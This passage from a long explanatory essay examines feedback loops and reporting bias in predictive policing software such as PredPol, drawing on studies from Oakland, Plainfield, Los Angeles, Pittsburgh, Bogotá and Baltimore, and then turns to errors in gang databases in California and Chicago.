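In a single run, the share drifts at first and then settles because each new ball changes it less. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the mean is 60 percent and the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. If the urn started with one record from each district, every final share between 0 and 100 percent would be equally likely. Two identical districts could then end up with very different levels of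 policing because of luck in the first few weeks.

Choosing the district by tossing a fair coin would avoid this. After 1,000 new records, about 500 from each district, A would have about 560 of 1,100 records, or 51 percent, and the effect of the old error would keep shrinking.

Now suppose that B's crime rate is 11 percent and A's is still 10 percent. Starting from 60/40, the daily probabilities of a new record are 0.060 for A and 0.044 for B. A gets 57.7 percent of the new records, so its share begins to fall. This looks like a correction, because A's true share of crime is 10 ÷ 21, or 47.6 percent. But the share doesn't stop there. Once A has 47.6 percent of the records, it gets only about 45 percent of the new ones, because it has both fewer visits and a lower chance of a discovery on each visit. The general rule is:

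odds that a new record comes from A = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (A's crime rate ÷ B's crime rate)

The last factor is below one whenever B has more crime. B's share of new records is then always higher than its share of existing records, so B eventually gets nearly all the patrols, even though it has only slightly more crime and started with fewer records.

The takeover can be very slow. By a rough calculation, an urn that kept every record would need about 7,000 of them to bring A down from 60 percent to 50, which would take nearly 180 years at one visit a day. The takeover is faster if the crime rates are further apart or if old records expire, as they do under PredPol's one-year window.

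Ensign and colleagues tested the model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, letting records expire. They paired the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with the runner-up, which had 379, and then with an area picked at random, which had 7. Estimated drug use was much more even, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first area 56.7 percent of the time in the first pairing and 61 percent in the second. In simulations of 1,000 days, the model moved towards sending the officer to the first area every day in both pairings.

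### A rule for discarding records

The urn goes wrong because a district's new records depend on its crime rate multiplied by its number of visits. Ensign and colleagues propose to cancel out the visits by discarding some of what the officer discovers. The police would keep a discovered record from A only with probability 1 − p, and one from B only with probability p. The expected additions per day are then:

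from A: p × A's crime rate × (1 − p)

from B: (1 − p) × B's crime rate × p

Both lines contain p × (1 − p), so the ratio between the additions equals the ratio between the true crime rates, whatever the current value of p. A's share of the records therefore moves towards its true share of crime. The table applies the rule to the example with p = 0.6.

| Crime rates in A and B | Discovered records | Expected daily additions from A | Expected daily additions from B | A's share of new records |
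|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Keep all | 0.0600 | 0.0400 | 60.0% |
| 10% and 10% | Discard by the rule | 0.0240 | 0.0240 | 50.0% |
| 10% and 11% | Keep all | 0.0600 | 0.0440 | 57.7% |
| 10% and 11% | Discard by the rule | 0.0240 | 0.0264 | 47.6% |

The drawback is that the rule discards data. If two districts, A and B, have equal crime but A gets 90 percent of the visits, it discards 82 percent of all discoveries. An alternative from survey statistics is to keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the chance of a patrol. In this example, each record from B would then count nine times as much as one from A, so a few chance discoveries in B could change the forecast a lot.

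The rule filters only what goes into the software, so a police department could use it without access to a vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years of patrols in Oakland. Without the filter, the division of patrols varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. With the filter, the division was still noisy but fluctuated around the correct level.

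A real department would need to know how often officers had patrolled each place, and it would have to mark every record as discovered or reported. Patrol data of this quality seems to be rare. The Markup asked dozens of agencies how their officers had responded to PredPol's forecasts, and only two supplied any data. Records from one of them, Plainfield, New Jersey, showed responses to less than 2 percent of the predictions, and it was impossible to tell how much of this low rate was due to poor record-keeping.

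The rule also can't correct for what officers do once they arrive. Suppose drug use is equal in both districts but officers search twice as many people per visit in A. They will discover twice as many offences there, and the filtered records will settle at two-thirds from A and one-third from B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on discoveries and reports tracking true crime rates, and that their solutions might not work otherwise, which is a serious limitation for the Oakland drug arrests.

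### Reported incidents

Residents can report a crime in either district wherever the officer is, so reported incidents bring the records closer to the true crime rates. Suppose that reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, that reports match the true crime rates, and that these rates are equal. With p at 0.6, the new records from A and B are in the ratio (0.6 + 1) to (0.4 + 1), or 1.6 to 1.4. A gets 53 percent of them instead of 60, and its share gradually falls to the correct 50 percent.

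If the crime rates differ, a much smaller error remains. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives A a final share of 46.4 percent, compared with a true share of 47.6 percent. For the two busiest areas in Oakland, it sends about 60 percent of patrols to the busier one. The correct share is 56.7 percent, and the share rises to 100 percent when only discovered incidents count. As the researchers stress, reported incidents can't entirely remove the distortion, but in these examples they remove most of it. In their simulations, however, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

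PredPol's developers base much of their defence on the distinction between crimes that the public reports and records that depend on officers' discretion. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. They write that a feedback loop may still be possible, but that it would favour places where people call the police. They say pessimism may be warranted about systems that use arrests or crimes that leave a lot to officers' discretion.

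Bias in reported crimes could even lead to too little policing. Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, considers an officer who takes some burglary victims less seriously because of their race. The officer might record the burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report, which would lower the predicted risk. An officer biased against suspects might record a more serious crime than took place, which would raise it. Brantingham expects the bias against victims to be more common in the data, since police learn of most crimes from the public.

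He also tested how much such errors would matter by removing between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes from a simulated set of 620 and re-estimating the model each time. The changes were mostly no larger than the normal variation between unbiased datasets. Adding crimes had a clearer effect, which became concerning above about 5 percent. But he added and removed crimes at random, and he acknowledges that the results might be quite different if the errors fell on clusters of events. This limitation matters for Oakland, where the worry is that errors accumulate in the same few neighbourhoods.

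It is also unclear which groups are less likely to report crimes. Brantingham cites Justice Department figures in which white victims leave more crimes unreported than Black and Latino victims. Isaac cites a study of the national victim survey from 1973 to 2005 that found non-white victims much less likely to report than white victims. Both findings are national, so neither shows how reporting varies within a single city.

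Crime reports may also depend on policing, although the urn model treats them as independent of it. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10 percent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. If sending more patrols to a neighbourhood has a similar effect, some reported incidents will also contribute to the feedback loop, though probably weakly. Police misconduct can reduce reporting. After Milwaukee officers beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls.

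### Deterrence and other omissions

Crime rates in the urn model stay the same however often the officer visits, but patrols are usually meant to prevent crime. Suppose that constant patrols would halve a district's crime and that part-time patrols have a proportional effect. Districts A and B both start with crime rates of 10 percent, and A gets 60 percent of the visits. A's rate falls to 7 percent and B's to 8 percent. A now gets 57 percent of the new records instead of 60, so its share of visits drifts back towards 50 percent. Strong enough deterrence could therefore stop the loop, but field trials would have to measure how much patrols deter crime in practice.

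Deterrence also makes the records harder to interpret. A district may have few crimes on record because patrols are preventing them, and crime could return if the software sends the officers elsewhere. The algorithm that Mohler and colleagues published does not account for this because it has no term for police intervention.

Real software also divides patrols less smoothly than the urn does. If PredPol marks 20 squares, the square ranked 21st gets no recommended patrol. Brantingham points out that a small bias can move a borderline square onto or off the list, but a square that always ranks near the top will stay there. Later simulations include more realistic detail. In *FairSense* (2025), police are more likely to discover incidents near predicted hotspots. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), patrols in a simulated Baltimore become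 less evenly spread over about a year.

Finally, Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 60 percent of the crime should get 60 percent of the police. They justify this by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime. A city may reasonably want a different division for drug possession, since a patrol that finds more of it also makes more searches and arrests. According to Ferguson in The Appeal, HunchLab recommended less deterrence-based policing for crimes that posed less of a threat to the community, to avoid unnecessary contact between officers and residents.

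## Tests of crime prediction in Los Angeles, Bogotá, Baltimore and elsewhere

Oakland never used PredPol, but many other places did. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of the forecasts that PredPol had left exposed on the web. The company had made them for 38 American police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and early 2021. Each forecast was a 500-by-500-foot box that PredPol recommended officers patrol during a particular shift.

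The reporters matched each box to its census block group, the smallest area with recent figures on race and income. A block group usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in block groups that PredPol targeted less than the median block group or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households made up a larger share of the most heavily targeted block groups than of the jurisdiction as a whole.

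The average block group covered 28 blocks, while a box covered only about one, so the people inside a box could differ from those in the rest of the block group. The reporters therefore looked at individual blocks in 131 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In nearly two-thirds of these block groups, the forecasts clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

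These figures show who lived in the areas the software flagged, but they don't show whether the forecasts were wrong. If burglars strike more often in poor neighbourhoods, software with perfect records would also send patrols there. In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would give Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The team found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt the change, and its chief executive told The Markup that doing so would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if police records correctly show where the victims are, because the software has no other way to find those neighbourhoods.

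The Markup also found that, in the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in a targeted area was the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. Either the patrols had no effect on arrests or officers were not following the forecasts.

### Plainfield's unused forecasts

Officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said the city's patrol records were sparse because the police department had bought crime prediction software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This lack of use made Plainfield a good place to test the software's accuracy, because when officers do visit a predicted location and no crime occurs, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented the crime.

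The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares the forecasts for February to December 2018 with the crimes that Plainfield's police recorded. The reporters removed the 129 forecasts for boxes that officers had happened to visit, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as a hit if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the predicted shift, and enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or less than half a percent, were hits. The Markup also reported this result in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

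That percentage makes the software look worse than it was. The software produced 80 forecasts a day, while the police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even if each crime had matched exactly one forecast, the hit rate would have been only 336 ÷ 23,631, or 1.4 percent. A more informative measure is the share of the recorded crimes that fell inside a matching box, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent.

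The reporters judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it was probably a good deal better for robberies and aggravated assaults. By a rough calculation, the boxes for these crimes covered about 2 percent of Plainfield's six square miles at any given time, so randomly placed boxes would have contained about 2 percent of the crimes. The software's boxes contained 20 out of 139, or 14 percent. For burglaries, the boxes covered nearly 4 percent of the city and contained 8 out of 116 crimes, or 7 percent.

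Predictions that are better than random guesses may still be of little use to a department whose officers already know the area. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which used the software and later dropped it, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

The Plainfield test also can't reveal skewed records, because a prediction counts as a hit only if the police learn of a crime. If burglary victims in one neighbourhood never called the police, the software would be unlikely to send officers there, and the lack of reports would make that look correct.

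### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, the Los Angeles police ran a randomised trial in three divisions, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, an analyst in the division chose 20 boxes for patrol, and PredPol's algorithm independently chose another 20. One of the two sets, selected at random, went onto that day's maps. Officers knew that the boxes marked high-risk places, but not that an algorithm had chosen some of them.

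At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's boxes and by 3.5 percent with the analysts'. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to see whether the algorithm changed who got arrested. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were founders and directors of PredPol. The researchers found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of arrestees who were Black, Latino or White. The p-value was 0.70 for arrests across the divisions as a whole and 0.40 for those inside the boxes.

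Each division had about the same number of arrests on both kinds of day, though Southwest had slightly fewer on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, however, officers made roughly twice as many arrests when the algorithm had chosen the locations. The researchers attributed this to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its boxes also had more crime. To check, they divided the arrests in the boxes by the crimes recorded there.

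| Division | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm's boxes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.75 |

This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed in these three divisions. It doesn't show that the records behind the forecasts were unbiased, because the analysts also used the department's information. If burglary victims in one part of Foothill rarely called the police, the analyst and the algorithm would both have overlooked that area, and arrests would have looked alike on analyst days and algorithm days.

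A feedback loop would have been hard to detect for a similar reason. The maps switched at random from day to day, and what officers recorded on an algorithm day became part of the history available for choosing boxes on later days, with or without the algorithm. Any distortion that built up over the months would have affected both sides of the comparison. The trial also kept the number of boxes in each division at 20, so it couldn't show whether software would move patrols from one division to another.

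Dividing arrests by recorded crimes has the same weakness, because the number of recorded crimes depends on who reports crime. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were already biased, and that arrests are an imperfect measure of stops and searches. They also limit their conclusion to software that uses reported property crimes.

### Boxes with and without patrols

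The Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol. To measure how the patrols themselves affect a place, researchers need similar boxes that officers were not told to visit. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found such boxes in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people.

On 20 November 2019, the police there added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast for the day shift, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol kept generating the old set of boxes, but officers no longer received them. Jabri compared boxes from the old set before and after the change, adjusting for each box's recent crimes and for boxes that appeared in both the old and new sets.

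Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 30 percent, or 2.9 incidents per thousand boxes per shift, from an average of 9.3. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no change to a fall of about 60 percent. A second method, comparing boxes just above and just below PredPol's cut-off, gave a fall of 64 percent.

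Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per thousand boxes, more than the average of 0.5. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or that officers heard the shots themselves. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the evidence was weaker.

This is rare evidence about feedback in software that a police department was using. The forecasts were based partly on calls about gunfire, so a patrol that led to more of these calls could raise the forecast for its own box the following week. But serious crime fell by about five times as many incidents as gunfire calls rose, which would have lowered the forecast. If the software gave every incident equal weight, the patrols would on balance have made a box less likely to reappear on the map. A department that included traffic incidents might get the opposite result, because officers create most of those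 records themselves.

Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in some arrests. For serious violent crime, arrests of White people fell in and around the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people did not. The difference was statistically significant when the surrounding boxes were included (p = 0.019), but the evidence was weaker for the patrolled boxes alone (p = 0.085). Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. There was no clear racial difference for burglary and vehicle theft.

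These results are compatible with the Los Angeles trial. If any extra patrol widens disparities, patrols chosen by an analyst and by an algorithm will widen them equally, and comparing the two will show no difference in disparities. The department did not track its cars, so Jabri had to assume that officers followed the maps. The disparity in traffic arrests also probably depends more on what officers do once they arrive than on errors in past crime reports, so correcting those errors might not remove it.

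A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that what officers do in predicted hot spots matters a great deal. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones in half. For a year from November 2017, they told officers each week about the predicted hot spots in one half but not those in the other. Serious violent crime was 25 percent lower in the hot spots that officers knew about, a difference of 24 crimes. Only foot patrols had a significant effect.

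The Pittsburgh police had told officers to talk to residents and avoid a zero-tolerance approach, and the researchers found no sign of excessive arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. Few arrests also mean few newly discovered incidents, so patrols of this kind would contribute little to a feedback loop.

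### Overlooked victims in Bogotá

None of these field tests could compare police records with crimes that victims never reported. So Akpinar and colleagues simulated a city in which they knew about every crime, to test the vendors' defence of software trained on victims' reports.

The simulation is based on Bogotá because the city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes the results for each of 19 districts. The survey asks whether people have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it to the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent across the districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

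The researchers simulated six years of crimes with an aftershock model like PredPol's and adjusted the number in each district to match the survey. Then they deleted crimes at random until only the reported share remained, which in Usaquén, for example, was 13 percent. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Each model predicted which 50 one-kilometre squares would have the most crime the next day. They repeated this for 189 days in each of 50 simulated histories.

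The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. On average, the model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén only 20 percent of the correct number and Kennedy 126 percent. The last column of the table shows why, listing the average level of true crime a square needed before the model trained on reported crimes would select it.

| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Share who reported | Reports per 1,000 residents | True crimes per day needed for a hot spot |
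|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 140 | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, but its residents made fewer reports per person than Kennedy's residents did. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol. The absolute numbers in the last column are low because the researchers scaled down the population to save computing time.

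The forecasts also left victims in Usaquén with too few patrols, whereas most criticism of predictive policing is about neighbourhoods that get too many. Because the number of hot spots was fixed at 50, each unwarranted patrol in Kennedy left a more dangerous place elsewhere without one.

Officers in this simulation discovered no crimes, so a feedback loop couldn't have caused the distortion. A simple moving average of past crimes produced much the same errors, so the distortion didn't depend on PredPol's mathematics either. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate helped, but the adjusted forecasts often picked the wrong squares within a district.

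The researchers simulated the crimes with the same kind of model that they then fitted, which gave the software favourable conditions. A real forecast might have other errors as well. The size of the effect would also differ in a city with smaller gaps in reporting. American victims report 63 percent of robberies and 61 percent of aggravated assaults, according to a national survey that Akpinar and colleagues cite, so there is less room for such extreme differences than in Bogotá.

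It is also unclear which American neighbourhoods would be worse off. Akpinar and colleagues cite research that found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and how readily its residents report crime. In one study, 44 percent of assaults in which both the attacker and the victim were Black were reported, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. If a city's Black neighbourhoods report a larger share of crimes, software trained on those reports would send them too many patrols even if no officer behaved unfairly.

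Researchers are still looking for ways to find such gaps without a survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses patterns in crime records to find comparable areas and check whether their records are consistent. It warns that a difference found this way is not an estimate of missing crime.

### Software and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

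A city that stops using predictive software must still decide where to send its officers, and many departments would go back to maps of past crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Samin Semsar and colleagues, examines whether those maps are fairer than the software. It compares PredPol's published algorithm with two conventional hot-spot maps of Baltimore, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on crimes from a year or more.

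They treated real police records from 2019 as a complete list of the city's crimes. Each day, the method under test decided where to send the officers, who numbered 40 or 400 depending on the scenario. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75 percent. In half the scenarios, victims also reported 40 percent of crimes. The detected and reported crimes then went into the data for the next day's decision. Some scenarios included all types of crime and others only aggravated assaults, which made eight scenarios. The researchers ran each one 20 times over 300 simulated days.

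PredPol's patrols detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. The researchers measured racial fairness by the gap between the average share of officers in Black and White neighbourhoods, both before and after adjusting for how much crime each neighbourhood had. PredPol had the smallest gap in five scenarios before the adjustment and in six after it.

But PredPol's results tended to get worse as the days went by. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each kind of inequality grew.

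| What grew over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in patrols between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest by most measures, although the racial gap in the share of officers usually grew faster with the one-month map. On the last day, the long-term map detected the most crime in six scenarios. A longer simulation might therefore have reversed the ranking, but the trends were not steady enough to project forward. In some scenarios the racial gap shrank because patrols were moving from neighbourhoods of one race to those of the other, and it could have grown again once they passed the point of equality.

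The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. When it used only aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods that most often got more than their share of patrols were nearly all Black, apart from Downtown. When it used all crimes, most of them were White, including Canton and Mount Vernon. In Oakland, the same algorithm had targeted Black neighbourhoods when it used drug records. A department can therefore change which residents face more policing by choosing different crimes to include, even if the software and the records stay the same.

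These results depend on the assumption that Baltimore's police records list every crime, so the simulation, like the Plainfield test, can't account for crimes missing from the records. Semsar and colleagues also used the same reporting rate everywhere, which leaves out the differences in reporting that Akpinar and colleagues studied in Bogotá. The simulated patrols deterred no crime, unlike those in Pittsburgh and probably those in Jabri's jurisdiction. The simulation may therefore overstate how fast bias grows.

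The comparison with maps is still useful to a city choosing between maps and the software. Both methods rely on past crime records, and both developed biases when new records came partly from the patrols, so dropping the software would not by itself remove the bias.

### Predictive policing in 2026

PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023, according to The Markup. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it did not buy the source code for Geolitica's forecasts. The Plainfield results therefore don't show how accurate the replacement is, though gaps in reporting will affect any product trained on crime reports.

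Many departments had stopped using the software before then. Of the 38 agencies that The Markup studied in 2021, 20 had stopped before January of that year, and Los Angeles stopped in April 2020.

In July 2026 the R Street Institute described place-based prediction as promising but with mixed results, and considered careful, transparent versions a natural extension of hot-spot policing. In field trials, Pittsburgh's patrols reduced violent crime, while a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime.

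Some recent uses of predictive policing go beyond mapping burglaries. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, reported in September that Border Patrol units analyse financial data and have local police pull over people who are not suspected of any particular crime. EPIC, a privacy organisation, identifies the units as Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*. It objects that the teams hide their involvement behind local police, and it wants lawmakers to restrict federal agencies' use of predictive policing and of financial and travel data.

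Wrong or misattributed bank records could make these stops worse, but the objection would apply even if every record were correct, because accurate records would not give the Border Patrol a reason to suspect a driver of a crime. In Usaquén, by contrast, better data could help the overlooked victims.

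## Gang databases in California, Chicago and London

Police keep lists of people they suspect of belonging to gangs. They can add someone without a conviction or even an arrest. Gang membership is harder to verify than a burglary, which has a date and usually a victim who can describe it. Officers infer membership from clothes, tattoos, friends and remarks.

Police agencies across California share a database called CalGang. In November 2015, it listed more than 150,000 people, about 65 percent of them Hispanic and 21 percent Black, according to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016). CalGang is an index to other documents. An officer who looks up a name finds a gang and the reasons the person was linked to it, and is supposed to read the arrest report or field notes behind those reasons before taking any official action.

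### How a person enters CalGang

Before adding someone as a gang member, a trained officer generally has to confirm that the person meets at least two of ten criteria, though an admission during a jail housing interview is enough by itself. The table lists the criteria, how often agencies used each one when first entering someone, and how many of the uses that the auditors checked lacked adequate support.

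| Criterion | Share of first entries using it | Unsupported uses in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% | 31 of 136 |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% | 28 of 98 |
| Has gang tattoos | 43% | 16 of 104 |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | 30% | 6 of 63 |
| Seen in gang dress | 25% | 7 of 33 |
| Jail interview | 24% | 3 of 35 |
| Arrested for offences consistent with gang activity | 11% | 29 of 70 |
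| Seen displaying gang symbols or hand signs | 7% | 3 of 12 |
| Named by a reliable informant or source | 6% | 8 of 11 |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% | 0 of 1 |

Two criteria may not be independent evidence. A teenager who chats with a listed neighbour on a street that police consider gang territory could meet the criteria for both associates and location in a few minutes. The auditor cites academic work suggesting that young people in such neighbourhoods may struggle to avoid meeting the criteria.

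CalGang is supposed to delete a record after five years, but the five years start again each time officers add a new criterion for gang membership. Someone whom officers stop every few years could therefore stay in the database indefinitely.

The auditors examined the Los Angeles and Santa Ana police and the sheriff's offices of Santa Clara and Sonoma counties. At every agency except the Los Angeles police, a single officer or analyst could decide whom to add to the gang database. A Sonoma sergeant who made about 95 percent of his agency's entries was also responsible for auditing the region's records.

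### What the auditors found in the files

The auditors reviewed 25 people from each of four agencies and compared the 563 criteria in their records with the source documents. They found inadequate support for 131 criteria, or 23 percent. Many people still had enough supported criteria to qualify, but 13 of the 100 did not belong in the database on the evidence available. Seven of those 13 were in the Sonoma sample. Four agencies can't represent the whole state, so 13 percent isn't an estimate for all of CalGang.

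One man was in the database partly because he had supposedly admitted gang membership in a jail interview. The interview record showed that he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with that gang. The only criterion with any support was that he had associated with gang members, and the evidence was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left.

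Entries based on arrests were particularly weak. In nine of the 29 unsupported cases, the auditors could find no arrest. In the other 20, police had arrested the person for something common, such as drug possession or a probation violation. When the auditors questioned an entry based on illegal possession of ammunition, a Sonoma official replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime." This reasoning is circular, because the arrest was supposed to help show that the person was a gang member.

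A search of the whole database found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police entered them. Agencies had listed 28 of them partly for admitting gang membership. Mistyped birth dates are the obvious explanation, but the errors show that nobody had checked the entries.

Errors in dates also kept people in the database too long. The auditors found 628 people whose deletion dates were beyond the five-year limit, including 257 who were due to stay for more than another century. One record had a criterion dated 9992, so the software scheduled the record for deletion in 9997. A separate programming fault had kept three people in the system for seven to 13 years after their records should have been deleted.

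The auditors found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang to support an expert's opinion on whether someone was a gang member. In another case, a jury had apparently received a CalGang printout. Three agencies said they had used the database to screen applicants for jobs or the military, which its governing board had decided was improper. In all these cases, a person looked up a name and relied on the gang label, without any automated score. Police officials, however, told the auditors that being in CalGang had little effect on anyone because the database only pointed to other documents.

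Few people could object, since adults had no general right to learn that they were listed. From 2014, a state law required police to notify children and their parents before adding a child, with some exceptions. Los Angeles and Santa Ana failed to show that they had given proper notice for more than 70 percent of the 129 juvenile records that the auditors reviewed. Sonoma and Santa Clara stopped adding juveniles, and the number of juveniles added statewide fell by 48 percent in a year. Fewer than 3 percent of the designations were challenged, but this is little evidence that they were accurate, because the letters the auditors saw did not explain the reasons for a designation well enough for a family to contest it.

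### Invented admissions in Los Angeles

The auditors checked only that the database matched the officers' paperwork. They generally accepted what officers had written about tattoos, dress and symbols, so they would not have caught an officer who lied. Los Angeles did fairly well on this test, with adequate support for 23 of the 25 people checked there.

In 2020 prosecutors charged several Los Angeles police officers with falsifying the cards on which they recorded street stops. The officers had allegedly written that people admitted gang membership when body-camera video showed no admission. That July, California's attorney general barred other agencies from using the CalGang records that the Los Angeles police had created. The ban protected people whom officers had falsely listed, but it also kept other agencies from using accurate records, since nobody could quickly tell which ones were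 false.

The state had already tightened its supervision after the audit. According to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 19 Responses*, the state law AB 90 requires the state justice department to publish an annual report on the database, and the report for 2019 included audit results. Published results make careless entries easier to notice, but finding invented ones takes evidence from outside the paperwork, such as video.

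### Chicago's gang arrest cards

Chicago's "gang database" was a collection of at least 18 forms and computer systems. One of the largest parts consisted of gang arrest cards, which officers filled out when they arrested someone they believed to be in a gang. Over 20 years, police designated 134,242 people as gang members on these cards, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections*, a summary of its 2019 review. Black and Latino males made up 91.3 percent of these people. Thirteen of the city's 77 community areas accounted for more than half of the cards.

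Gang violence is also concentrated, so that concentration doesn't prove the cards were wrong. But the cards also reflect where police made arrests, most of which were for misdemeanours or petty offences, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation.

Techdirt's *Chicago PD's Gang Database Is A Horrific Mess* (2019) reproduces some of the review's figures:

- 15,174 people had no specific gang on record, although police had listed them as gang members.
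- 15,648 people had no reason for the designation on any card.
- 21,380 people, or nearly 16 percent, had more than one date of birth.
- 6,233 people had more than one race.

The missing reasons are the most serious of these problems, because a reviewer can't test a designation that has no stated basis. In California the auditors could at least compare a claimed admission with the interview record. Conflicting birth dates can lead to confusion between people who share a name. ProPublica reports that people could be added to the department's systems without anyone checking for this.

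Some entries were impossible or abusive. The review found 80 people with a recorded age of zero, and ProPublica had earlier obtained a list with 15 people over 100. Officers had also typed insults into the occupation field, according to The Chicago Reporter, a local news outlet.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General recalled in a 2021 follow-up that the police department had no procedure for telling people they were on file, hearing appeals or regularly removing old designations, so someone who left a gang at 19 could still be listed as a member at 40.

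### Who searched the Chicago records

More than 500 outside agencies could see Chicago's gang data, and the police couldn't supply a complete list. Between 2009 and 2018, 337 of these agencies ran more than a million searches, over a third of all searches. The county sheriff searched most often. Federal immigration authorities ran more than 32,000 searches, or about 3 percent of the outside total.

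These counts may be too high. Chicago's public schools appeared as the third most frequent user, but school officials said they didn't use the database at all. A police spokesman told The Daily Line (2019) that the search log also recorded views of other information, such as school safety plans, so some entries may not have been searches of the gang database.

Chicago's Welcoming City Ordinance limits the city's cooperation with immigration enforcement, but in 2019 its protections excluded people with gang associations. An immigrant added to the list because of an officer's unverified belief could therefore lose those protections without any court deciding whether the belief was true.

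Dozens of people said in lawsuits and at public hearings that immigration authorities had targeted them, or that they had lost job opportunities, after police wrongly listed them. The inspector general concluded that the department's failures had caused lasting damage. CBS News' *Inspector General Urges Overhaul Of Flawed CPD Gang Database* (2019) reports that people on the list are also more likely to be denied bond after an arrest. That difference can't all be attributed to the list, because people whom police consider gang members may also face more serious charges or have longer records.

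In most of these decisions, an official looked up a name. The data could also enter an automated score, because the fifth version of the Strategic Subject List counted gang affiliation. If a card was false, an officer could see both the gang label and a score partly based on it, which would seem to confirm the label.

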